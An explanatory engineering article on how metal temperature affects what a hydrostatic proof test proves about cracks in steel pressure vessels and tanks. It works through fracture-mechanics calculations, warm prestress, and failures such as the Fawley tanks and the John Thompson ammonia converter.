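# Test temperature, brittle fracture and pressure tests that do not cover service conditions

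## Hydrotests and the brittleness of cold steel

A hydrotest is a proof test for pressure vessels, storage tanks and pipes. The builder or operator fills the equipment with water, loads it above its working level, holds the load and checks for leaks, distortion and cracks. The result depends on temperature because most vessels are made of carbon or low-alloy steel, which is tough when warm and can turn brittle when cold. A vessel with a cracked wall may hold the full test pressure on a mild day and break at a lower pressure in a hard frost. A pass is therefore evidence about one vessel at one temperature, and how far it applies beyond that depends on how cold steel breaks.

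Testers prefer water because it stores little energy. Chemical Processing's *Use water to check vessel integrity* explains that air expands far more than water when a wall gives way, and that water is just as cheap and easy to get. *Air Power!* (2013), a bulletin for plant workers from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), describes two accidents during tests with air. In one, a flange failed on a pipe about a metre across at about 125 bar, killing one person and injuring 15. In the other, a leaking valve let air into a tank that nobody had meant to pressurise, and the tank took off and landed on the process rack. A drawback of water is that the steel soon takes on its temperature.

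A hydrotest is meant to show that a vessel is strong enough, does not leak and has no large cracks. For strength, the British vessel standard BS 5500 required a test stress of at least 1.25 times the design stress, according to TWI, the welding institute, in *Industrial Member Report Summary 599/1997* (Bell, 1997). The test reveals leaks directly, along with some kinds of bad workmanship and poor material. Engineers have to infer the absence of large cracks. If a crack above a certain size would have broken the vessel under the test load, and the vessel held, then it contains no crack that large. Engineers ran proof tests for a long time before anyone worked out what that size was. *Significant Issues in Proof Testing* (Chell, McClung and colleagues, 1994), a review for NASA, dates the first quantitative interpretation of a passed test to 1959.

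A hydrotest's evidence of strength carries over well to colder service, because the yield strength of steel, the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently, rises as the metal cools. *Fracture Analysis Diagram Procedures for the Fracture-Safe Engineering Design of Steel Structures* (Pellini and Puzak, 1963), written for the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes this effect. However, cooling can invalidate the inference about cracks drawn from the same test.

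### Crack, stress and cold

In brittle fracture, metal cracks suddenly, with almost no stretching beforehand. Pellini and Puzak give three conditions for it at ordinary design stresses: a crack or sharp notch, enough stress to deform a little of the metal at its tip, and a temperature low enough for that metal to split rather than stretch. When all three are present, the crack runs at several thousand feet per second. Elastic strain energy already stored in the wall drives it, so the pressure need not rise any further. A ductile tear, by contrast, advances only while a load keeps forcing the metal beyond its yield strength.

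The outcome depends on a very small volume of steel at the tip of a crack, where stress concentrates. The metal there can respond by plastic flow, in which planes of atoms slide over one another. This blunts the tip, and the surrounding metal takes up the load. *Theory of transition from brittle to ductile fracture* (2023) describes the deformed zone as a shield that stops the stress at the tip from rising rapidly. If the metal flows too slowly, its crystals cleave, or split along flat planes. Yankova, Jivkov and Patel (2021), in *Incorporation of Obstacle Hardening into Local Approach to Cleavage Fracture*, describe how this happens in ferritic steel, the family that includes ordinary carbon steels. Hard particles, such as carbides and sulphides, crack first. Some of these cracks spread into the surrounding grain, and the metal fails when one of them passes the grain boundaries without stopping.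 Because one crack is enough, toughness depends on where the particles lie, and two samples from the same plate, broken at the same temperature, can give quite different values.

Cooling makes it harder for the atoms in ferritic steel to slide past one another. They slide through the movement of dislocations, which are line defects in the crystal. Ferritic steel has a body-centred cubic structure, in which one kind, the screw dislocation, needs heat to move easily. The energy needed to split the crystal hardly changes over the same temperature range, so below some temperature the steel cleaves instead of deforming. Metals with a face-centred cubic structure have a very low barrier to plastic flow and usually show no such change, according to DoITPoMS's teaching page *Ductile-brittle transition temperature*. Aluminium alloys and austenitic stainless steels have this structure, so they do not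 usually become brittle when cold.

Researchers are still studying why the change is so abrupt. *Ductility and Brittle Fracture of Tungsten by Disconnection Pile-up on Twin Boundaries* (2026) notes that most body-centred cubic metals soften suddenly as the temperature rises. One explanation, summarised by Xi'an Jiaotong University, is based on experiments with chromium. Screw dislocations must reach about 0.7 of the mobility of edge dislocations, the other main kind, before the crystal can keep producing new dislocations. Below that ratio, each source produces dislocations only once. Results for iron also support the model.

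Engineers learned about the brittleness of cold steel when welded merchant ships cracked in cold weather during the Second World War. One of them, the Schenectady, split in two in the Portland shipyard in 1943. Constance Tipper, a Cambridge engineer, identified the transition from ductile to brittle behavior while studying the failures of the Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo vessels of the period.

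Pellini and Puzak showed how narrow the range is by setting off explosives above plates of wartime ship steel, each with a small brittle weld on it to start a crack. At −7 °C (20 °F) and below, the plates shattered while still flat. Warmer plates bulged before they cracked. Above about 21 °C, cracks no longer spread into metal that was loaded only elastically, and above 60 °C the plates tore only a short distance, even when the explosion bulged them into a full hemisphere. Less than 30 °C separated plates that shattered from plates in which cracks stayed near where they began. The term "transition temperature" therefore refers to a range, and its value for a given steel depends on which property the laboratory measures.

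### The Charpy and drop-weight tests

The most common measurement is the Charpy test, in which a pendulum swings down and breaks a small notched bar. The height the pendulum reaches afterwards gives the energy the bar absorbed. Lucon and McCowan, in *Impact Testing*, attribute the test's wide use in industry to its speed, low cost and easy preparation. According to *The History and Importance of Impact Testing* (Siewert, Manahan and colleagues, 2000), laboratories did not get results consistent enough for a general standard until about 1960. A laboratory that breaks a series of bars at falling temperatures gets a curve of absorbed energy with a high shelf, a steep drop and a low shelf. Construction codes can then specify a minimum energy at a given temperature.

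However, Charpy energy is only an index of toughness. The test bar has a machined notch where a damaged vessel has a crack, and a notch lets much more of the metal deform plastically before the bar breaks. The bar is also far smaller than the wall of a heavy vessel, and its fracture energy does not convert directly into the size of crack that a wall can tolerate at a given pressure. Five years after his work with Puzak, Pellini argued in *Advances in Fracture Toughness Characterization Procedures* that there are serious limits to interpreting Charpy results quantitatively within the transition range, and that engineers should calibrate them against tests that use real cracks.

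The drop-weight test measures a steel's nil-ductility temperature. The tester lays a bead of brittle weld metal on a steel plate about 13 centimetres long, cools the plate, sets it across two supports with the bead underneath, and drops a weight on it. A stop under the middle lets the plate bend only until its surface begins to yield. At that point the bead cracks, leaving a sharp flaw about half an inch long in the plate. The tester repeats this at intervals of 10 °F (about 6 °C), and the nil-ductility temperature is the highest at which a plate breaks. Pellini and Puzak found the result highly reproducible and the same whichever way the mill had rolled the plate. They also related it to the behaviour of large structures. In plate loaded to half its yield strength, running cracks stopped once the steel was about 17 °C above its nil-ductility temperature, and at the full yield strength the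 margin was about 33 °C.

The drop-weight test does not represent a whole vessel. It uses one small flaw, and a larger crack needs less stress to start running. The steel comes from one plate, which may differ from the next plate or from the weld between them. The test result is a temperature, so an engineer needs fracture mechanics to find out whether a particular crack will run at a particular pressure.

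### Stress intensity, and what moves the transition

Fracture mechanics starts from the assumption that the structure already contains a crack. It combines the stress and the size of the crack into one number, the stress intensity K, which measures the load on the crack tip. For a fairly small crack in a simple structure, Benac, Cherolis and Wood (2016), in *Managing Cold Temperature and Brittle Fracture Hazards in Pressure Vessels*, give the approximation

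K = 1.12 σ √(πa)

where σ is the stress that the metal would carry at that spot if there were no crack, and a is the depth of the crack. The steel's fracture toughness, written K_Ic, is the value of K at which the crack starts to run. For any stress and temperature there is therefore a critical crack size, the smallest crack that will run. Cooling leaves K as it was and lowers K_Ic, so the critical size shrinks. A crack that was harmless in warm metal can become dangerous without growing at all.

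Pellini and Puzak report that investigators at the Battelle Memorial Institute checked the link between crack size and stress in tests that were, in effect, hydrotests run deliberately cold. The investigators welded discs of brittle ship plate into a steel sphere nine feet across, put cracks roughly 4 to 16 inches long in the discs, and pressurised the sphere with brine at −12 to −4 °C, below the plate's nil-ductility temperature. Longer cracks began to run at lower stresses. The sphere was made of a much tougher steel, chosen to stop each crack as it left the disc, so the team could weld in a new disc and repeat the test.

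Pellini warned that most structures contain zones, typically where parts join, in which the steel is at its yield stress even though the calculated stress is low. Welding can also create such zones. A weld shrinks as it cools while the cold metal around it resists, leaving a residual stress that can be as high as the yield strength even with no pressure in the vessel. This adds to the stress from pressure. Pellini and Puzak concluded that below the nil-ductility temperature, a small crack in such a zone may start to run at almost any applied stress. If the applied stress is below about 35 to 55 megapascals, the crack stops when it leaves the zone, but if it is higher, the crack can go through the whole wall.

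Post-weld heat treatment relaxes most of this stress. Without it, a vessel may fracture, as an ammonia tank in South Africa did. According to Benac and colleagues, the tank was not stress-relieved when it was new or after later weld repairs near the seam of its domed end, and its steel had a transition temperature above the surrounding air temperature. A leak then apparently chilled the metal, and a four-foot piece of the end blew out.

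Welding can also raise the transition temperature, because it can leave coarse grains and hard zones next to the joint. Cutting with an electric arc has a similar effect. Benac and colleagues describe a forged nozzle in which a worker had gouged a groove this way and nobody had removed the hardened metal. The nozzle lasted five years, then developed a 46-centimetre crack during a cold start-up.

Thickness also makes steel more prone to brittle fracture. In a thin plate, the metal at a crack tip can draw in from the sides as it stretches, but in a thick plate the surrounding metal prevents this, so there is little flow. *Nanoscale ductile fracture and associated atomistic mechanisms* puts the stress needed to make the metal at the tip yield at up to about three times the normal yield stress. Cleavage can occur before that stress is reached, so a thick wall can be brittle at a temperature where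 a thin wall of the same steel is tough.

Toughness also depends on how the steel was made. High carbon lowers it, as do sulphur and phosphorus, which older steels often contain in larger amounts. Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* discusses measurements on old and new ship plate. The Liberty steel was probably brittle well above the freezing point of water, and it varied more from lot to lot than any other steel measured. Some plate from 1920 did better. Ship steel from 1995 was not brittle above 0 °C, which is about as cold as the sea gets.

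### Tests that are too warm or too cold

Suppose an owner tests an outdoor vessel in summer and runs it through the winter. The test load is higher than the working load, but the steel is also tougher when warm. If the added toughness outweighs the extra load, the critical crack size is larger in the test than in service. A crack between the two sizes will pass the test and can then break the vessel at normal pressure on a cold day. Chell and colleagues point out that, in tough materials generally, large defects survive the proof load, so the test screens out few of them. Warm testing still has some value for cold service. Bell notes that the overload itself can improve a vessel's later resistance to brittle fracture, though this benefit is separate from the evidence the test gives about cracks.

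A test can also be too cold. Chell and colleagues warn that if the metal is much less ductile during the test than it will be in service, the overload may start cracks that would not otherwise have formed. The vessel may break during the test, or it may survive and go into service weaker. Benac and colleagues describe a thick-walled separator that had just been fitted with a new nozzle, which was properly welded and stress relieved. The crew filled the vessel with water, began to raise the pressure and stopped at nightfall. Overnight the metal cooled below the minimum temperature for a wall that thick, and the vessel cracked when the crew raised the pressure again in the morning.

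Chell and colleagues do see a real advantage in testing a brittle material at a temperature where it is less tough than in service, because a vessel that survives the overload in that state can contain only small cracks. But more vessels break in such a test, including some that would have worked safely for years. Current practice tends to avoid this breakage. Under the American code, testers keep the metal about 17 °C warmer than the minimum design metal temperature, the coldest at which the vessel may carry its full design pressure. A vessel that passes may therefore later operate with its metal colder than it was during the test.

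## What a passed test proves at another temperature

A passed test can also apply to colder service, within limits that depend on how far the test load exceeded the service load and how much toughness the steel loses between the test and service temperatures.

Suppose a vessel holds at a test stress σ_t and a metal temperature T_t, and let K(T) stand for the steel's fracture toughness at temperature T. By the formula for small cracks, a crack of depth a had a stress intensity of 1.12 σ_t √(πa) at its tip. If that had reached K(T_t), the crack would have run. It did not, so every crack in the vessel is shallower than

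a_t = (1/π) [K(T_t) / (1.12 σ_t)]²

In service, at stress σ_s and temperature T_s, the shallowest crack that will run is

a_s = (1/π) [K(T_s) / (1.12 σ_s)]²

The pass covers service if a_s is at least as large as a_t, because any crack able to break the vessel in service would then have broken it in the test. The constants cancel, which leaves

K(T_s) / K(T_t) ≥ σ_s / σ_t

If the test stress is 1.3 times the service stress, the right-hand side is 0.77, so the steel in service must have at least 77% of the toughness it had in the test. A test that meets this condition is a bounding test for cracks, meaning it is at least as severe as service. If the condition is not met, a vessel with a crack of depth between a_s and a_t can pass the test and break later in service.

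AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, part of a handbook used by US Air Force engineers, credits Tiffany and Masters with suggesting in a 1965 publication that an ordinary structural test could also serve as an inspection for cracks. Engineers first applied the idea to rocket motor cases and tanks, after numerous launch failures at Cape Canaveral.

The constants cancel only if the test and the service load stress the crack in the same way. Chell and colleagues point out that a component may be at greatest risk during start-up, when uneven heating stresses it severely, whereas the test applies only internal pressure. The condition also assumes that no crack has grown and the steel has not changed since the test.

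Neutrons in a nuclear reactor raise the steel's transition temperature year by year. The operators of the High Flux Isotope Reactor, a research reactor in Tennessee, therefore repeat the hydrotest periodically. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *HFIR Vessel Probabilistic Fracture Analysis, Considering Success of Hydrostatic Proof Tests* (1999) explains that the test pressure, temperature and interval allow for crack growth and embrittlement between tests, and for the worst credible operating condition. Counting a pass as evidence lowers the calculated probability of failure, which lengthens the permitted life. The evidence still applies only within a temperature limit. *Life extension analysis of the High Flux Isotope Reactor vessel* (1995) estimated a life of up to 50 years at full power, with a minimum operating temperature of 85 °F (29 °C).

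### A worked example

The master curve, a standard description of how the toughness of ferritic steel rises with temperature, supplies realistic numbers:

K = 30 + 70 exp[0.019 (T − T0)] MPa√m

T0 is the temperature at which the median toughness is 100 MPa√m. Laboratories can find it by breaking small Charpy bars that already contain a crack. They then convert the measured toughness to the value expected for a specimen 25.4 mm thick, as *Mechanical stability paradigm for prediction of rpv service life* (2012) describes.

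Suppose a wall 100 mm thick is made of a poor steel with a T0 of 40 °C. Pressure produces a stress of 160 MPa in service and 208 MPa in the test, and the crew runs the test with the metal at 20 °C. The steel's toughness at that temperature is 78 MPa√m. The service stress is 77% of the test stress, so service requires 77% of that toughness, or 60 MPa√m. The steel is at least that tough down to about −5 °C, so the pass covers service up to about 25 °C colder than the test.

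Welding also leaves residual stress, and *A Review of Proposed Upgrades to the High Flux Isotope Reactor* (Simonen, 2001) notes that some is likely even in a vessel that has had post-weld heat treatment. With 100 MPa of residual stress acting in both the test and service, the total stresses are 308 and 260 MPa. The test pressure is still 30% above the working pressure, but the stress on the crack is only 18% higher. The steel must therefore keep 84% of its toughness, or 66 MPa√m, which it does only down to about +5 °C. More residual stress brings the ratio of the two totals closer to 1, so the pass covers a smaller drop in temperature.

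Suppose this vessel then operates at −10 °C, where its toughness is 57 MPa√m. The test has ruled out cracks deeper than about 16 mm, but a crack of about 12 mm is now enough to break the wall. A 15 mm crack has a stress intensity of 75 MPa√m during the test, just below the toughness of 78, so the vessel passes. At −10 °C and normal working pressure, the stress intensity falls to 63 MPa√m, but the toughness has fallen to 57, so the crack breaks the wall.

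Warming the water makes the test safer for the vessel, but makes a pass weaker evidence that the vessel will resist brittle fracture at colder temperatures. The table shows the same calculation for four test temperatures.

| Metal temperature in the test | Deepest crack that survives, with residual stress | Coldest service covered, without residual stress | Coldest service covered, with residual stress |
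|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 11 mm | −31 °C | −19 °C |
| 20 °C | 16 mm | −5 °C | +5 °C |
| 40 °C | 27 mm | 19 °C | 27 °C |
| 60 °C | 47 mm | 41 °C | 48 °C |

The crack depths are less certain than the temperatures. The formula holds for cracks that are small compared with the wall, and it assumes the residual stress is uniform over the crack's depth. Real cracks also have length, so Chell and colleagues use a curve of depth and length pairs instead of a single critical size. They add that plastic flow at the crack tip increases the load driving the crack, so the true critical sizes are smaller than a purely elastic calculation gives.

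### Scatter in toughness

The master curve gives a median. Individual results spread widely around it, because the toughness of each sample depends on where its hard particles lie. Bolinder, Eriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Warm Pre-Stressing mechanisms*, a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, give a common formula for the probability that a crack has run by the time its stress intensity reaches K:

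P = 1 − exp{ −(B/B0) [(K − K_min) / (K0 − K_min)]⁴ }

where B is the length of the crack front, B0 a reference length, K0 a measure of typical toughness, and K_min a floor below which cleavage does not occur. With K_min at its customary value of 20 MPa√m, the steel in the example has a median toughness of 78 at 20 °C. One result in twenty falls below about 50, and one in twenty exceeds about 103.

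Safety calculations usually assume that the steel is worse than average, but this assumption is unsafe for the test itself. If the metal around a crack was unusually tough, the vessel could have passed with a larger crack than median toughness suggests. Chell and colleagues therefore recommend a high estimate of toughness for the test and a low one for service. AFGROW quotes a US military guide that also calls for an upper-bound value when engineers work out which cracks a test has ruled out. With the one-in-twenty high value for the test and the one-in-twenty low value for service, a test at 20 °C covers the vessel with residual stress only above about 68 °C, so it would not cover service even at 20 °C.

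Chell and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can seriously reduce the apparent value of a test, and that many analyses use the same toughness data for both conditions. They use the stricter method because a crack may be in tough metal during the test and later grow into less tough metal. If the crack does not grow, its tip stays among the same particles, so metal that was unusually tough during the test will probably still be unusually tough in service. Using the high value for both conditions, or the low value for both, puts the limit between about 0 and 6 °C, close to the original answer of +5 °C. The effect of scatter therefore depends largely on whether the crack grows after the test.

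A long crack front also meets more particles than a short one, so a heavy wall tends to be less tough than a 25.4 mm specimen of the same steel. For a crack front 100 mm long, the formula moves the coverage limit only slightly, to about +3 °C. But the cracks that survive the test and break the vessel at −10 °C are about 8 to 10 mm deep instead of 12 to 16 mm, so an inspector has to find smaller cracks.

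### A test colder than service

If the same vessel, with its residual stress, were instead tested at 0 °C for service at 60 °C, the crew would need brine or antifreeze to keep the test water from freezing. The steel's toughness would be 63 MPa√m in the test and 132 MPa√m in service, so the coverage condition would hold by a wide margin. However, a 15 mm crack would have a stress intensity of 75 MPa√m under the test load, which exceeds the toughness at 0 °C, and the vessel would break. At 60 °C and working pressure, the same crack would have had a stress intensity less than half the steel's toughness.

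The formula gives a critical depth in service of about 66 mm. The true figure is probably lower, because 66 mm is two-thirds of the wall thickness and the formula is meant for small cracks. Even so, the owner has destroyed a vessel that could have run safely as long as the crack did not grow much.

A vessel that survives such a test has no crack deeper than about 11 mm, which leaves a lot of room for later growth. The US Air Force sought the same assurance for the F-111, a combat aircraft with high-strength steel in the structure that carries its wings. It tested the aircraft at −40 °F (−40 °C) before clearing these parts for flight. According to AFGROW, the Air Force has generally used proof tests on major airframe parts only as a last resort. It accepted the method because other inspection tools could not reliably find cracks close to the critical size. A cold test is easiest to justify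 when inspectors would miss the dangerous cracks and a failure in service would be far worse than a failure on the ground.

### Warm prestress

The coverage condition considers only the information a test provides. Its critics argue that a warm overload also changes the metal at the crack tip, mostly for the better. Warm steel flows under the load and blunts the tip. When the pressure is released, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched zone and leaves it in compression. A later load must overcome that compression before it can open the crack, so the vessel may resist fracture in the cold better than the steel's ordinary toughness suggests. Engineers call this effect warm prestress.

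A central reason for testing oil tanks with water, according to *Brittle Fracture of Old Storage Tanks Can Be Prevented* (de Wit, 1990), is that metal at defects and awkward joints yields during the test, which removes the peaks of stress and blunts the cracks. Most stored liquids have 0.7 to 0.9 times the density of water, so a tank full of water carries about 1.1 to 1.4 times its service load, and the lighter contents never load the defects and joints as heavily again. De Wit wanted owners to repeat the test after any repair or re-levelling, which can create new peaks, and to avoid testing in cold weather, when the metal may not yield enough to help.

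De Wit's argument depends on this protective effect, because the coverage condition gives tanks little margin. For a liquid with 0.9 times the density of water, the steel must keep 90% of its test toughness. On the master curve used above, and with no residual stress, a test at 20 °C would cover service only down to about 11 °C. As evidence, de Wit reports that no tank built to the British standard BS 2654 had suffered a brittle fracture in 30 years. That standard requires a water test but also sets toughness requirements for the steel, so nobody can tell from the record how much the test contributed.

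Laboratory work gives firmer support. The benefit that Bell noted is called warm prestress. TWI tested for it by pulling apart large steel plates, some plain and some welded, with and without a warm overload beforehand. *Effects of Warm Prestress on Residual Stress and Fracture* (Hadley, 2017) compares the results with current British assessment methods. The gain in apparent toughness agreed with the standard model, and a simple model of how an overload relaxes residual stress gave a reasonable estimate of the highest stresses left in the welds.

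That relaxation is itself a benefit, though a modest one in the worked example. If the metal yields at 260 MPa, the test leaves about 50 MPa of residual stress instead of 100, but the stress at the crack during the test also reaches only 260 MPa instead of 308. By simple arithmetic, the coverage limit moves from about +5 to about +1 °C.

The largest body of data comes from nuclear research. In *Analysis of Warm Prestress Data*, Macdonald, Embley and colleagues (1995) examined 174 experiments on pressure-vessel steels. In every experiment, the specimens had a higher apparent toughness than the steel without prestress, and none broke while the load on the crack was falling. In five especially severe tests, the team loaded large specimens at 204 °C until the cracks tore forward by up to 0.6 mm, held the specimens hot under load for four hours and cooled them to −129 °C. The specimens still carried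 at least 7% more than the warm load before they broke. In *Pressurized Thermal Shock Experiments with Thick Vessels*, Bryan (1988) found that warm prestress also inhibited cleavage in a cracked vessel with a wall 148 mm thick.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a report warning that earlier experiments had not adequately separated the effect of warm prestress from ordinary scatter in toughness. Macdonald and colleagues compared prestressed specimens with control specimens of the same shape, and every result differed from the controls in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. The effect is real, but its size in a hydrotested vessel remains in doubt.

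Much of the nuclear research concerns a vessel that cools while still under load, as a reactor might in an accident. *Effects of Warm Pre-Stressing on the Transition Toughness Behavior* (1990) states that nobody had reported cleavage in a cracked structure that was loaded warm and then cooled under a constant or falling load. Bolinder and colleagues cite later experiments in which specimens did break while cooling under a held load, and they warn that a small rise in load at that stage could be enough. A hydrotested vessel follows a different path, because the crew releases the pressure before the metal cools and the operator raises it again when the metal is cold.

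Bolinder and colleagues found this second path less beneficial. In their calculations for a realistic reactor accident, most of the protection came from the rise in yield strength as the loaded metal cooled. The stress around the crack stays at the level reached in the soft, warm steel, which is lower than the same load would produce in cold steel. A vessel emptied after its test loses most of this protection. It keeps the compression, the blunted tip and another benefit that the Swedish experiments confirmed. The warm load breaks or loosens some of the hard particles near the crack while the steel is still tough enough to stop the damage spreading, and those particles can no longer start a fracture.

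Overloads can also do harm. Chell and colleagues note that a proof test can turn blunt flaws in welds into sharp cracks, and that where the test load compresses the metal beyond yield, it leaves residual tension after it is removed. One of the team knew of a notched bar that broke for this reason while its compressive load was being removed. Bolinder and colleagues add that most defects occur in welds, and that how welding stress and warm prestress interact still needs study.

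In the worked example, warm prestress would have to raise the apparent toughness at −10 °C by about 15% to make every crack that survived the test safe. An increase that large might be possible in well-prestressed steel. But the usual definition of warm prestress assumes that the first load is applied above the transition range, where the steel is fully ductile, and a steel with a T0 of 40 °C is still inside that range at 20 °C. Owners of old, poor steel have the most to gain from the effect, but a test on a mild day may not be warm enough to produce it. Chell and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave the benefit out of a proof-test calculation, because a small amount of crack growth in service can move the crack tip beyond the metal that the overload protected.

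## Tanks and vessels that broke during cold tests

Most brittle failures of pressure vessels reported between 1960 and 1970 happened during hydrotests, according to Benac and colleagues. Reynolds (2007), in *99 Diseases of Pressure Equipment*, blames how the tests are run. Crews often neglect to heat the water, and they test in cold weather. Inspectors do not always check carefully enough for cracks beforehand, and the people who plan a test may know little about brittle fracture. A new vessel also bears its highest load for the first time during the test, with any cracks from its construction still in place.

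These failures were never common. Theobald (1984), in *Pressure Vessel Failures*, cites a British survey from the late 1960s that covered 12,700 vessels. Ten had failed before they entered service, three of them catastrophically. A cold test can catch a dangerous vessel or destroy one that would have worked safely, as the earlier example of a test at 0 °C for service at 60 °C showed. Which of these happened depends on how cold the vessel would have been in use and how heavily loaded.

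### The Fawley oil tanks

Esso lost two new tanks at Fawley, its refinery in Hampshire, in February and March 1952. The first was a crude oil tank 42 metres across and 16 metres high. Its wall had nine rings of welded plate, thinning from 28 mm at the bottom to 6 mm at the top. TWI's *Fawley crude oil storage tank* reports that the crew began the hydrotest on 30 January and stopped when a vertical crack 0.6 metres long appeared in the bottom two rings. They emptied the tank, repaired the crack and started again on 11 February, with the air near freezing and the water at 4 °C. The next day, when the water had reached 90% of the tank's height, the wall split from bottom to top. The shell tore away from the floor and collapsed, leaving the floating roof lying on the base.

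The steel met its specification, but the mill had not guaranteed its toughness. Its Charpy transition ran from about 0 to 15 °C, and the test took place near the cold end of that range. De Wit puts the stress in the bottom ring at 51% of the yield strength, well within what the design allowed, and estimates that the plate should have absorbed 27 joules at −5 °C. It came close to that only at about 20 °C.

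Both cracks began where inspectors had taken samples. Under the American tank code that Esso's builders followed, inspectors checked the welds by cutting out small boat-shaped pieces, and a welder then filled the grooves. All but one of the samples were satisfactory, although the welds later turned out to vary a good deal in quality. The fracture that destroyed the tank started at a very small cavity that the welder had left at the bottom of one groove, in the weld between the two lowest rings. Investigators were puzzled to find much larger defects elsewhere in the shell. They found no sign of a shock or a blow and reached no conclusion about how the fracture began.

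About a month later, a neighbouring tank for gas oil split during its hydrotest but stayed in one piece. It was slightly wider and lower than the first tank and was built from the same steel to the same code. The water was again at 4 °C, though the air had warmed to 9 °C. The fracture started at a partly repaired crack in a vertical weld of the bottom ring. The faces of this older crack were black, so it already existed when nearby welding heated it.

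TWI reports that later studies traced both failures to dynamic strain ageing, which the repairs had probably caused in the steel. When a welder fills a groove close to an existing flaw, the metal at the tip of the flaw warms to a few hundred degrees. The new weld shrinks as it cools and pulls on the flaw, concentrating strain at the tip while the metal there is still hot. Nitrogen and carbon atoms dissolved in the steel move easily at such temperatures. They collect around the dislocations produced by the strain and hold them in place. Once the steel is cold, those dislocations cannot slide to blunt the tip, so the metal cleaves under a much smaller load. A strain of a few per cent is enough, and it does more damage in hot steel than in cold. Coarse-grained steels made without aluminium are especially prone to this ageing, because aluminium combines with the nitrogen and keeps the grains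 small.

Strain ageing would explain why a tiny cavity broke a tank that contained much larger defects. The cavity lay in a thin zone of brittle metal, whereas the metal around the larger defects was presumably tougher, so the critical crack size would have varied across the shell. The calculation of what a passed test proves uses one toughness for the whole wall. In a tank like this, the result would have been reassuring for most of the plate but wrong for the repairs. An inspector who ranked the defects by length would have started with the harmless ones, and each repair could have embrittled the metal at the tip of another flaw.

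The crack of 30 January had given the crew some warning. It too began at a repaired sample groove, and welders had filled other grooves in the shell the same way. Its length showed that a crack could run through the plate well beyond the weld where it started. The repair fixed only that crack, and the crew then put the remaining grooves under load with water only a few degrees above freezing.

Both tanks might have survived for a time in warmer weather, but in service they would have gone through cold Hampshire winters. Water at 90% of the tank's height presses on the bottom ring as hard as a full tank of liquid 0.9 times as dense as water, which is at the heavy end of the range for stored oils. The crude oil tank therefore broke at about the load it would have carried when full of a heavy crude. On de Wit's figures, the gas oil tank broke at a lower stress, about 100 megapascals. It would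 have reached that stress when full of a liquid 0.81 times as dense as water, and gas oil is usually a little denser than that. De Wit also states that brittle fracture does not occur in plate below about 75 megapascals, but a full tank of this design would have exceeded that stress even with the lightest stored liquids.

The test temperature was realistic too. De Wit's guideline for old British tanks with thick walls assumes that the metal may cool to 0 °C in service, which is slightly colder than the water at Fawley. Both tanks broke under conditions that could have occurred during an ordinary cold spell when they were holding oil, so the tests identified dangerous tanks.

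The tanks might have passed a test in July and even gained from warm prestress, though it is unclear whether strain-aged metal would have yielded enough to benefit much. The industry chose instead to improve the steel and the inspection. Inspectors began to use radiography rather than cut samples from welds, and purchasers began to require a minimum Charpy energy. According to TWI, steels with such a minimum greatly improved the safety of storage tanks.

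### The John Thompson ammonia converter

In December 1965, John Thompson, a fabricator in Wolverhampton, was testing an ammonia converter for a chemical plant at Immingham. The vessel was 18 metres long and weighed 167 tonnes, with a wall 150 mm thick. TWI's *John Thompson pressure vessel* gives the design pressure as 35 N/mm² (350 bar) at 120 °C. The planned test pressure was 48 N/mm² at workshop temperature, provided this was at least 7 °C. A bolted flange kept leaking, so the crew had to release and restore the pressure several times. The air and water were below 10 °C when the gauge first reached 34 N/mm² and the vessel broke with "a kind of dull thud".

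Four large pieces flew off the vessel at Wolverhampton. One, weighing about two tonnes, went through the workshop wall and landed 46 metres away. Only one person was hurt, with a minor injury, which was partly luck. Reynolds considers the consequences of a brittle fracture in a properly run hydrotest fairly low, with usually only the vessel lost. But Irvine (1970), an engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, points out in the lectures *Fracture* that a large volume of water can hold enough energy to drive long cracks and throw fragments.

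The fracture started at two small cracks about 15 mm below the outer surface, beside the weld that joined the end flange to the shell. Hydrogen had probably caused the cracks. Molten weld metal absorbs hydrogen, much of which escapes if the joint is kept warm after welding. The welders had stopped heating the joint as soon as they finished it, so hydrogen remained in the steel as it cooled. The forging also contained streaks with extra carbon and alloying elements, which were more likely to crack.

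The cracks ran into weld metal with very little toughness. Cracks this small might have done no harm in tough steel. The specification required the weld to absorb 38 joules in a Charpy test at 20 °C. At 7 °C, samples from the broken vessel absorbed 12 to 25 joules, which investigators took to be the lower shelf of the Charpy curve. They blamed the post-weld heat treatment. The fabricator should have held the joint at 620 to 660 °C for six hours, and the instruments hanging from the furnace roof had shown no problem. Later measurements on similar parts suggested that the weld had reached only 520 to 610 °C, depending on the position around the joint. The weld metal stayed hard and kept much of its residual stress.

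Heat-treating the weld at the correct, higher temperature would have reduced its residual stress, but it would probably still have been almost as brittle during the test. When the investigators heated samples of the failed weld to 650 °C for six hours, their Charpy energy improved considerably, but only at 20 °C and above. The test specification allowed water at 7 °C, while the toughness requirement applied at 20 °C, so a vessel that met every requirement could still have been brittle during its test.

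Irvine counts four pressure cycles before the failure but does not settle whether they lengthened the original cracks. None of the earlier attempts had reached 34 N/mm², so they gave little evidence that the vessel could carry that pressure.

The converter broke at 97% of its design pressure, so it could not have carried a full working load while cold. At its design temperature of 120 °C the weld was probably much tougher, and an operator who always warmed the vessel before raising the pressure might have used it for years. But a single start-up at high pressure with cold metal could have broken it while it was full of compressed gas. The test revealed that the vessel was badly made largely because the water was cold. In water at 30 °C, the converter might well have reached 48 N/mm² and gone to Immingham with its cracks undetected.

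The British Welding Research Association, which later became TWI, investigated the failure. Its 1966 report recommended that designers of thick vessels in high-strength steel use fracture mechanics to set their criteria for avoiding fracture. It also recommended pressure testing above the steel's transition temperature. TWI's *The 50-year view of fracture* (2015) still considers this good advice. It acknowledges that in 1965 engineers had no standard test for fracture toughness and no established procedure for judging whether a cracked vessel was fit for service. Even so, the fabricators should have known how to prevent hydrogen cracks, and they could have run Charpy tests and controlled the furnace better.

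Irvine was sceptical of rules based on a transition temperature and called the general idea "a myth". He thought the stress, the stored energy and the size of the crack matter at least as much. The objection is reasonable because the investigators' advice does not specify which transition temperature to use or how far above it to test. But cold, brittle steel clearly contributed to the failure at Wolverhampton. A warmer test would have been safer for the vessel but less likely to expose its cracks, so a tester who follows the advice has to rely more on inspection.

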